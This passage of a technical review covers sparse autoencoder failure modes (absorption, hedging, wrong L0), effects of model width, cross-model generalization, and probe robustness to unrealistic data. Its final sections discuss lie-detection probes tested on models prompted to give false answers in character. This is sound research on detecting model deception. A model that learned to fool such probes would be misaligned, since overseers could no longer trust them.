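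One example does look like hedging. When the team added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, the new latent came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use for these and other kinds of links. The two are nearly nested, like A and B.

### Two latents for two features

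Now give the SAE a second latent. It can reconstruct A and B exactly in at least two ways:

| Solution | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Active latents for A alone | Active latents for A and B | Average over all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Active for A, writes A | Active for B, writes B | 1 | 2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Absorbed | Active for A unless B is present, writes A | Active for B, writes A + B | 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 |

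Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, but absorption has the lower sparsity penalty, so training favors it. Latent 1 is then inactive on half of A's occurrences, although its decoder direction is exactly right. By contrast, the latent in the one-latent SAE was active whenever A was present, but its decoder direction was wrong.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that an L1 SAE can move gradually from the honest solution to the absorbed one. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully absorbed). Latent 1 has the encoder direction $A - \delta B$ and writes $A$, while latent 2 has the encoder direction $B$ and writes $B + \delta A$. When both features are present, latent 1 has the value $1 - \delta$ and latent 2 has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

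$$(1-\delta)A + (B + \delta A) = A + B.$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty applies to the sum of the latents' values, which averages $0.2(2 - \delta) + 0.2$. This average falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so any increase in absorption lowers the loss.

In the proof, latent 2's direction grows longer as the latent absorbs more of A. Many SAEs instead keep directions at unit length, so latent 2 needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$ at full absorption. The average sum is then about 0.48, so absorption still reduces the sum, but by less.

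In toy experiments, SAEs with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, absorption affected the latents for that pair but not the other two. Partial absorption occurred even without strict nesting. When the more specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, the general latent's value fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both features were present.

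### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to find absorption in language models, because every word has a definite first letter. They trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter and looked for SAE latents that detected the same letter.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on the word "short", where a latent that responds to variants of "short" was active instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

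An intervention showed that the language model used the S direction in the "short" latent to name the first letter. Setting this latent to zero impaired the model's performance on the task far more than zeroing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the S direction from the latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

To measure how common this is, they applied the same reasoning to many words:

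1. Find the latents that best detect a letter.
2. Find words for which all of these latents are inactive, although the probe detects the letter.
3. Estimate how much each active latent helps the model name the letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has by far the largest effect and its direction overlaps with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. It was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when L0 was low. Absorption also occurred in SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents share the absorbed direction. But first letters are an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" always starts with S, and looser relations between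 concepts may produce less absorption.

Hedging and absorption make it hard to fix an SAE by changing its width alone. A narrower SAE may have less absorption only because it has no room for the specific latents, and it will hedge more.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Another way to study width is to move latents from a large SAE into a small one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) calls this method stitching and applies it to GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to nearly 100,000 latents. A latent from the large SAE is "novel" if adding it improves the small SAE's performance, because it carries information the small SAE lacked. "Reconstruction latents" behave much like latents the small SAE already has and can replace them.

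The novel latents show that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, which is expected. But the reconstruction latents show that a larger SAE also represents some of the smaller SAE's information differently.

Hedging could make stitching misclassify a latent. Suppose we add a perfect latent for B to the one-latent SAE for A and B, without further training. When both features are present, the old latent already writes 0.76 of B, so the reconstruction contains 1.76 of B instead of 1. Average squared error rises from 0.07 to 0.18, so B's latent doesn't count as novel under the stitching criterion, even though the small SAE had no latent for B.

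Leask also trained "meta-SAEs", which treat the decoder directions of one SAE as activations and break them into smaller parts. The latents of a large SAE were often combinations of latents from a smaller one. Chanin and colleagues describe an earlier example of the method, in which a latent for "Einstein" split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A larger SAE therefore doesn't necessarily bring researchers closer to basic units. Leask suggests that researchers either look for another way to find such units or choose the SAE size that suits their task.

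The language model may have an Einstein feature even if the Einstein latent can be split. Absorption would also produce a latent whose direction combines the name with its first letter. The decomposition shows that the latent's direction has parts, but not whether the model uses them as one feature or several.

### Which scores get worse with width

SAEBench shows how width affects several metrics at once. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven architectures at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and averaged the results over L0 values from 40 to 200. The table summarizes the trends on Gemma-2-2b. "Loss recovered" measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

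| Metric | Most architectures as width grows | Matryoshka SAEs as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretation | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse |
| SCR with a fixed number of deletions | Worse | Generally better |
| Sparse probing | Little difference | Little difference |

As an autoencoder gets wider, its reconstruction and automated interpretation scores can improve while absorption gets worse. An absorbed solution reconstructs activations perfectly, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe. A researcher who looked only at those two scores would conclude that wider is better for every architecture.

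The absorption trend is the more convincing of the two declines, because it agrees with the derivation and with the separate tests on Gemma Scope SAEs. The decline in SCR is harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues saw the same decline when they varied the number of deleted latents, so it may not be only because deleting 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that wide SAEs split one concept across many latents. Chanin later found SCR unreliable, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that an SAE is worse.

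Every SAE in the comparison was also trained on the same 500 million tokens. A larger dictionary has more weights to learn from the same data and more latents for rare features, so longer training might reduce its disadvantage.

### What Matryoshka training changes

A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct activations from nested parts of its dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one version with fixed sizes for these parts and another with sizes chosen at random for each training batch.

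The pair A and B shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose a two-latent SAE without biases must also reconstruct the activation from latent 1 alone. In the absorbed solution, latent 1 is inactive when A and B are both present, so the inner reconstruction misses both features. This gives a squared error of 2 in 20% of samples, or 0.4 on average. If latent 1 is instead active whenever A is present, the inner reconstruction misses only B, and the average error is 0.2. Absorption still saves an active latent, but it now increases the inner reconstruction error.

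In the same calculation, the average inner error is only 0.08 if latent 1 points along (0.85, 0.53), the mixture from the one-latent example. The inner part of the dictionary is in effect a narrow SAE, so hedging lowers its loss. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

They propose to balance the two errors, which push latent 1's encoder in opposite directions. Hedging adds some of B to it and absorption subtracts some. Their version gives the loss of each nested part $m$ its own weight $\beta_m$:

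$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\left(\|a - \hat{a}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\right) + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

This is an ordinary Matryoshka SAE when every $\beta_m$ equals 1, and an ordinary SAE when only the full dictionary has a weight above zero.

In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 made the errors almost cancel. Training began from the correct solution, so this test shows that training stays close to that solution, not that it would find it. When the three specific features occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the general feature's appearances, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, 0.17, the general latent still hedged toward the most common specific feature and was slightly absorbed by the rarest.

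The team then trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2b with nested parts of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, using ten random seeds for each setting. The best setting multiplied the weight by about 0.75 at each step inward, leaving the innermost part with a weight of about 0.32. It beat both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, TPP and a measure of feature splitting. SCR scores were best with larger inner weights, which the team couldn't explain. Given Chanin's doubts about both SCR and TPP, sparse probing is the best evidence here that balancing helps.

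Balancing may not make the latents more reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested structure keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones reappear in another training run or at another L0.

### How a wrong L0 mixes features

An SAE can have enough latents and still mix features if too few may be active at once. Suppose the SAE in the earlier example with features A and B has two latents, but only one can be active per sample. If one latent represents A and the other represents B, the SAE must leave out a feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.2. If one latent represents A and the other represents A + B, the error is zero.

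*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives a more general argument. Suppose latent $i$ is active with strength $m_i$, while feature $j$ is present with strength $m_j$ but has no active latent because the available places are taken. Tilting latent $i$'s direction by a small amount $\varepsilon$ toward feature $j$ recovers part of the missing feature and lowers the squared error by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. In samples where feature $j$ is absent or has its own active latent, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the gain is larger than the added error, so training moves away from the correct directions even if it starts there.

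They confirmed this with five features in 20 dimensions, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. At an L0 of 1.8, even an SAE that started with the correct directions mixed some of the first feature into the latents for the others. When they made the correlation negative, those latents gained a negative component of the first feature. No mixing occurred when the first feature was uncorrelated with the others.

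The proof doesn't fully explain these results because it covers SAEs without biases, and the SAEs in the experiments had them. Without biases, the proof predicts positive mixing whenever two features occur together and one has no latent of its own, whatever their correlation. A bias can account for the average amount of each feature, so that only correlations matter, as in the covariance calculation for one latent. This would explain why some mixing was negative and why uncorrelated features didn't mix.

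A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at three values of L0:

| L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed features, and those for common features were the worst |
| 11 | The SAE learned all the features exactly |
| 18 | Some latents mixed features, but many were correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and at low L0 the correct SAE would rank below the incorrect one on such a plot.

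How training reached the right L0 also mattered. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered. This may help explain why starting with more active latents and gradually reducing the number was one of the changes that improved Claude's SAE on SynthSAEBench.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

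Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a way to detect mixing in language models, where the true features are unknown. Latents that contain some of the same feature should point in more similar directions, so the researchers averaged the absolute cosine similarity over every pair of decoder directions. In the toy model with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and 16-sparse probing on the datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues worked best near the same L0. They estimate the correct L0 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b to be about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

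Decoder similarity uses no labels and probing depends on them, so their agreement is useful evidence. But neither method counts the active features directly. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using decoder similarity to rule out an L0 that is clearly too low, not to find an exact value.

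The same L0 may also be too low for some latents and too high for others. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed purer than at 200, while others were active far too often. A BatchTopK SAE applies the same threshold to every latent, so a threshold that suits one may be too low for another. JumpReLU SAEs can set a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why they did better at probing when L0 was high.

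### Comparing widths at a fixed L0

The right L0 depends on width, because a narrower SAE represents fewer features and needs fewer active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this by training SAEs with 25 latents on the same 50 features. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common features are active at once, compared with 11 of all 50. The narrow SAEs' latents mixed features least when L0 was near 7.6, though hedging still caused some mixing.

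This makes it misleading to compare widths at a single L0. At an L0 of 7.6, the narrow SAE is at its best setting, while a 50-latent SAE has too few active latents and will mix features. A researcher would probably conclude that extra latents make the dictionary worse. At an L0 of 11, the 50-latent SAE is perfect and the narrow one has too many active latents, so the researcher would conclude the opposite.

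The same problem could affect results on language models. SAEBench averaged each width over the same range of L0, and absorption falls as L0 rises. If an SAE with 65,000 latents needs a higher L0 than one with 4,000, part of its extra absorption comes from the choice of L0. Testing this would require finding the best L0 for each width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed the shift in the best L0 only in the toy model, so its size in a language model is unknown.

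### Whether a correct L0 exists

Studies of Gemma-2-2b favor very different values of L0:

| Source | Evidence | L0 it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | First-letter latents, layers 0 to 12 | 25 to 50 |
| Chanin and colleagues | First-letter latents, layers 13 to 25 | 50 to 100 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Compromise across SAEBench metrics, layer 12 | 50 to 150 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Decoder similarity and sparse probing, layer 12 | 200 to 250 |
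| Karvonen and colleagues | RAVEL and TPP, layer 12 | Above 400 |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for all tasks. Lower values often make latents easier for people to interpret, while higher ones improve reconstruction and reduce absorption. The absorption study also warns against treating its results as an optimum, because the best value differed between letters.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could reply that the number of active features is a fact about the language model and doesn't depend on the researcher's task. In their toy model, the right L0 is unambiguous because one value recovers every feature exactly. Some of the disagreement may also come from poor metrics, such as TPP.

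Results on their own benchmark, SynthSAEBench, complicate this reply. The number of active features there implies that the right L0 for the recommended SAE is about 25, but the BatchTopK SAE detected features better at an L0 of 20. So even if researchers know the exact number of active features, matching L0 to it doesn't guarantee the best detection when the SAE is too narrow and its features overlap.

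For a language model, the number of active features may depend on how finely one divides its concepts. A mention of Einstein could count as one active feature or several, and the meta-SAE results give no reason to prefer either count. The evidence that L0 can be too low is stronger than the evidence for one correct value. This matters in practice because Karvonen and colleagues advise researchers to test new SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 200. If the estimate for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is right, that range ends where the SAEs would begin to work properly.

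## How the width and size of the model change the result

The number of features active at once matters for the choice of L0, and each active feature also adds noise to any attempt to read another. The amount of noise depends on the width of the model.

### Interference from other active features

Suppose a latent or a probe reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's unit-length direction. Leaving out the constant vector, the result is

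$$a \cdot d_i = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j\,(d_j \cdot d_i).$$

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference. If the directions are random, each dot product $d_j \cdot d_i$ averages zero and has variance $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With $k$ other features active at strength 1, the variances add to $k/D$, so the interference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/D}$.

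The number of features the model stores doesn't appear in this formula because inactive features contribute nothing. Storing more features increases the largest overlaps between directions, but only slowly. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's exact formula, a hundredfold increase from 16,384 features would raise the average largest cosine in 768 dimensions from 0.15 to about 0.18.

The table gives $\sqrt{k/D}$ for three synthetic tests and one language model. These values are calculated from the published settings, and the researchers do not report them.

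| Setting | Active features | Dimensions | Standard deviation of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues | 20 | 100 | 0.45 |
| Synthetic test of ConSDL | 60 | 768 | 0.28 |
| SynthSAEBench | 34 | 768 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | 200 to 250 (estimate) | 2,304 | 0.29 to 0.33 |

Features in SynthSAEBench have strengths of about 4 to 5 instead of 1, but this hardly changes the ratio of noise to signal. The benchmark's activations have an average length of 28, so a reading along a random direction has a standard deviation of about $28/\sqrt{768} \approx 1$, which is again about a fifth of a typical feature's strength.

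The gap between 0.45 and 0.21 may partly explain why most SAEs recovered almost nothing in the first test, while the best one reached an F1 of about 0.88 on SynthSAEBench. Suppose a detector knows every true direction and counts a feature as present when its reading passes a fixed threshold. Suppose also that all features are equally common and equally strong, and that the interference follows a bell curve. With the numbers from SynthSAEBench, the best threshold catches about 30 of the 34 active features and wrongly counts two or three inactive ones, for an F1 of about 0.9. With the numbers from the first test, the best threshold catches six or seven of the 20 active features and wrongly counts about 12 inactive ones, for an F1 of about a third.

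Interference can't be the whole explanation, though, because the TopK SAE recovered nearly all the equally common features in the noisier test. The two tests also differ in their firing rates, SAE width and measure of recovery.

The estimate for Gemma-2-2b comes from *Sparse but Wrong*. If it is right, this model may have more interference than SynthSAEBench, even though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the benchmark's dimensions to match a model of this size. They matched the largest overlap between directions, which depends on how many features the model stores, but the noise in a reading depends on how many features are active. The formula may also overstate the noise in a trained network, because the network's feature directions are not random. A wider model has less interference only if the number of active features grows more slowly than the width, and nobody knows whether it does.

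### Reconstruction that improves as recovery gets worse

In a synthetic test, researchers can change the number of dimensions without changing the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied it from 256 to 1,536 in SynthSAEBench and trained every SAE at an L0 of 25. By the formula above, interference is about 0.36 at 256 dimensions and 0.15 at 1,536.

For most architectures, explained variance fell as the dimensions shrank, as expected when noise increases. For Matching Pursuit SAEs, explained variance rose while MCC and F1, which measure feature recovery, fell. A researcher who judged these SAEs by reconstruction would therefore wrongly conclude that they work better at smaller dimensions.

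A Matching Pursuit SAE can reduce its error by picking latents for absent features. Even if its 4,096 latents were random directions in 256 dimensions, the best of them would usually remove about 6% of the squared length of the remainder left by earlier picks. In 1,536 dimensions, it would remove about 1%. An ordinary encoder computes all its values from the original activation, so it can't choose each latent to correct the error left by the others.

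Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the amount of training data, from about 100 million samples for the narrowest version to 300 million for the widest, because an SAE for wider activations has more weights. But the number of features stayed the same, so SAEs trained on the narrow versions saw each rare feature fewer times. This could account for some of their poorer recovery, though it doesn't explain why Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better with less data.

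Matching Pursuit SAEs can sometimes achieve both good recovery and good reconstruction. In one of the tests by Choi and colleagues, with 3,072 equally common features in 768 dimensions, these SAEs explained 95% of the variance and matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.99. The Matryoshka SAE, the best architecture on SynthSAEBench, reached only 0.82. Both this test and SynthSAEBench use 768 dimensions, so model width can't explain the reversal. But in this test, the SAEs had a latent for every feature, and the features were independent and formed no trees.

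### More features in the same number of dimensions

When Choi and colleagues varied the number of features, they kept the dimensions and the average number of active features fixed, so interference stayed at about 0.28. If interference alone determined recovery, the results should barely change.

| True features | Features per dimension | How often each is active | Average cosine, TopK | Average cosine, ReLU with L1 |
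|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 1.0% | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 9,216 | 12 | 0.65% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 0.49% | 0.18 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the TopK SAE fails almost completely, because random directions would score roughly 0.14. The standard ReLU SAE fails later but also declines sharply.

As the number of features grows, each becomes rarer. All the SAEs were trained on a fixed pool of one million samples. A feature appears about 19,500 times in that pool in the first row but only about 4,900 times in the last, so the SAE in the last row has four times as many directions to learn and a quarter as many examples of each. But the samples must contain enough information, because ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly from the same kind of data, so the problem seems to lie in how SAEs learn.

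Making some features more common than others hurt the TopK SAE with the fewest features but helped it with the most. With the most unequal firing rates, its average cosine fell from 0.98 to 0.76 for 3,072 features and rose from 0.18 to 0.36 for 12,288. One possible reason for the rise is that unequal rates give the SAE enough examples to learn at least the common features in the larger set. Neither the number of dimensions nor the amount of interference is enough to predict whether an SAE will succeed.

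Choi and colleagues also tested ConSDL on four trained networks whose activations also have 768 dimensions: the language models GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. Since the true features are unknown, they measured how well dictionaries from different random seeds agreed. The average cosine between matched directions was 0.84 for ConSDL and 0.82 for Matching Pursuit SAEs, the best of the six SAE types on this measure. ConSDL led by more on how similarly matched latents responded to the same inputs, with an average correlation of 0.78 against 0.69 for TopK.

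This second lead nearly disappeared on Pythia-160M, where ConSDL scored 0.77 and the standard ReLU SAE 0.76. ConSDL did not improve sparse probing on the language models either. With the largest dictionaries and five latents per probe, its average AUC on Pythia-160M was 0.78, compared with 0.80 for TopK. Training it also took about ten times as long. Its near-perfect synthetic recovery therefore led to more consistent dictionaries but did not improve detection of the concepts in these datasets.

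In one of their control experiments, Choi and colleagues found different problems in two networks of the same width. ConSDL normally penalizes similar directions and estimates the strengths of the active directions a second time, without the sparsity penalty. They removed both additions and trained dictionaries of 12,288 directions on CLIP and Pythia-160M at a similar L0. About 9,300 of the directions were near-duplicates and none were dead on CLIP, while about 9,800 were dead on Pythia-160M.

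### Networks that differ only in width

In trained networks, changing the width can also change what the network learns. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compares the behavior of image classifiers and small language models of many widths throughout training. It uses the maximal update parameterization, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width. Under some other parameterizations, very wide networks hardly change their internal features during training, so a comparison across widths would partly measure this effect.

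Beyond a certain width, networks had almost the same error and made nearly the same predictions on individual examples. That width depended on the task. It was about 128 channels per layer for a full pass through CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, and about 512 for ImageNet, a harder image set. A language model making one pass through the text collection Wikitext-103 needed about 4,000 dimensions.

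On harder tasks, narrower networks gradually fell behind the wider ones, so the width needed for agreement grew with training. Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 dimensions and GPT-2 Small has 768, and both were trained on far more text than Wikitext-103 contains. Neither model was part of the experiment, but these results give no reason to expect either to behave like a much wider model.

Some differences between networks come from their random starting weights, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes most of these. But when Vyas and colleagues averaged many narrow networks, the result was still worse than a single wide one, so narrow networks must also differ from wide ones systematically. By analogy, repeating an interpretability experiment on many seeds of a small model may give a precise answer that is still wrong for a larger one.

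They also compared internal representations using kernels, which are tables of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. A kernel's size depends only on the number of inputs, so kernels from networks of different widths can be compared directly. As width grew, both the kernels and the language models' attention patterns approached those of the widest network.

If two networks had exactly the same kernel, one set of activations would be a rotation of the other, and any SAE or probe for one would have an exact equivalent for the other. But near-agreement guarantees much less. A common measure of similarity between kernels is centered kernel alignment (CKA):

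$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where each row of $X$ and $Y$ is one network's activation for one input, after subtracting the mean, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 for perfect agreement. Because it squares variances, large directions count for far more than small ones.

Suppose two networks share one direction that holds 70% of the variance in each, and the remaining 30% is spread evenly over 100 directions that are unrelated between the networks. CKA is then

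$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 100 \times 0.003^2} \approx 0.998,$$

although the two networks agree on only one of their 101 directions. An SAE could learn almost entirely different latents from them. Rare features are especially likely to escape notice, because they contribute little variance.

Vyas and colleagues suggest that their results may extend to linear probes and to induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Researchers could test this directly by training SAEs and probes on networks like theirs, with the same depth, data and training recipe but different widths, and checking whether the same concepts get their own latents and whether the best L0 changes. The other cross-model studies below can't isolate the effect of width, because their models also differ in other ways.

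### Comparing models from different families

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the activations of 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

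They conclude that findings about how models process their input should carry over between architectures, while findings about later reasoning probably won't. The claim about later reasoning has better support. Untrained versions of the models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones, so high similarity can come from the shared architecture without any shared learning. Similarly, SAEs trained on a random network can have latents that are easy to describe.

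Usama and Chang's probes hardly transferred between models. A probe trained to predict which of one model's answers were correct averaged 66% accuracy on another model, but always guessing the more common outcome would have given 62.9%. When they removed the directions these probes relied on, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed, or 5.5% in a second test with more problems. The activations contained the information, but the models seem to have made little use of it there.

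They also switched off individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. For each of six models, they recorded the largest share of 30 correct answers that changed when they switched off a single head.

| Model | Parameters | Attention type in the paper | Largest share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Multi-head | 63% |
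| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | Multi-head | 47% |
| Gemma-1-2B | 2.0 billion | Multi-head | 43% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | Grouped-query | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.0 billion | Multi-head | 43% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | Grouped-query | 20% |

Usama and Chang attribute the difference to the attention type. In grouped-query attention, several heads share some of their calculations. But the effect also falls almost steadily with model size, with Qwen-2.5-3B the only exception. The number of heads could matter too, since removing one of a few heads does more damage than removing one of many. The attention-type labels also look doubtful, because Qwen-2.5 is usually described as a grouped-query model. The experiment shows that the importance of a single component can vary greatly between models of similar size, but we can't tell from it which difference between the models is responsible.

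### What it means for a finding to generalize

A finding can carry over to another model in one respect and not in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five such respects. Trott's examples are attention heads, but the framework can apply to any component. For a latent that detects French, the distinctions would be as follows:

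| Respect | What the second model would need to have |
|---|---|
| Functional | A latent that also detects French |
| Positional | That latent in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Developmental | A French latent that appears at a similar point in the model's training |
| Relational | A French latent with similar connections to other components |
| Configurational | A similar geometric arrangement, such as the same angles to latents for other languages |

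A researcher needs only functional agreement to say that language models generally represent French, but needs positional agreement to work out which layer of a larger model to train an SAE on.

Trott tested two of the five on 1-back heads, which attend mainly to the previous token, in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size was trained from nine random seeds. At 16 points during training, Trott recorded the strongest 1-back attention of any head in the model.

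These heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. The correlation between two models' training curves averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The layer where they formed was much less predictable. The smallest models differed only in their random seed, yet the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others.

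The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will be strongly correlated. The similar timing is more informative. The higher peaks may come partly from larger models having more heads, since the strongest of them would tend to score higher even if the heads were no more specialized on average. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't show whether they do the same job in each model.

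## How the realism of the data changes the result

A result can also depend on the text a model reads. In the studies below, real language models compute every activation, but some of the text comes from templates, scripts or other language models. Researchers use such text because natural examples of lies or dangerous requests are scarce and real personal data is private. The probe or SAE then has to work on text that is different from its training text, which is a distribution shift.

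### How a probe learns the wrong cue

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect harmful requests, using text in which every harmful request is a command and every harmless one is a question. The model represents harm along (1, 0) with strength 1, and command form along (0, 1) with strength 2. Harmful requests in this text then have the activation (1, 2), and harmless ones have (0, 0).

Either feature would separate the two classes. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights uses both, in proportion to their strengths, so it scores an activation $(x, y)$ by $x + 2y$. Its threshold lies at 2.5, halfway between the training scores of 0 and 5. Real text also contains harmful questions and harmless commands, and the probe gets both wrong:

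| Request | Activation | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | (1, 2) | 5 | Harmful |
| Harmless question | (0, 0) | 0 | Harmless |
| Harmful question | (1, 0) | 1 | Harmless (wrong) |
| Harmless command | (0, 2) | 4 | Harmful (wrong) |

If all four are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Testing the probe on more text from the training source would not reveal the problem.

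An SAE with one perfect latent for each feature would not prevent this. Researchers often pick the latent whose average value differs most between the classes. Here that is the command latent, so a single-latent probe would ignore harm altogether. The researcher can fix the probe by adding harmful questions and harmless commands to the training text, or by noticing what the command latent means and excluding it.

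### Lie detectors and scripted answers

Researchers train many lie-detection probes on true and false statements that they write themselves and insert into a conversation as if the model had produced them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers that three language models had produced themselves. For each question, a model gave a true answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one in the role of a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The instructions described the character but did not dictate the answers.

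On Llama 3.3 70B, most probes separated true from false answers with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe could succeed by detecting the character's instructions, because they preceded every false answer and no true answer. The researchers therefore put both the true and false answers after the instructions and retested the probes.

The researchers also built tests for specific misleading cues. In the compliance test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table shows AUCs for five of the earlier probes and a new one the researchers designed.

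| What the probe learned from | Original instructions | Same character's instructions for both answers | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, inserted as the model's answers | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True scientific facts, after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenes with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply when asked whether it had lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
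| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the instructions | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: facts, plus questions where the instructions demand a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All five earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, so they usually rated the obedient false answer as more truthful than the disobedient true one. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that truth and obedience normally go together because developers train models to be honest. The new probe's training data includes some instructions to give a false answer, so obedience no longer indicates truth.

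The new probe did best even though it was trained only on inserted answers. Training on answers the model had generated did not prevent the AUC of the probe that involves asking the model whether it lied from falling from 0.901 to 0.328. Separating truth from other cues in the training data seems to matter more than using answers the model produced itself. But the probes also differ in other ways, such as the tokens they read. A controlled comparison would involve training the same probe on inserted and generated answers to the same questions.

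The new probe's training data targeted the compliance cue, so its perfect compliance score is weaker evidence than its success on the characters' answers. However, removing one cue made the test less natural, because a model playing a flat-earther would rarely give the true answer. There are probably other misleading cues. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on asking about lies was nearly perfect on all three tests of specific cues, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

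### Conversations written by other models

Language models can write thousands of labeled conversations, but these may vary less than real ones. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes for three concepts on such conversations. Most experiments used activations from Gemma-3-27B, and four other models wrote the text.

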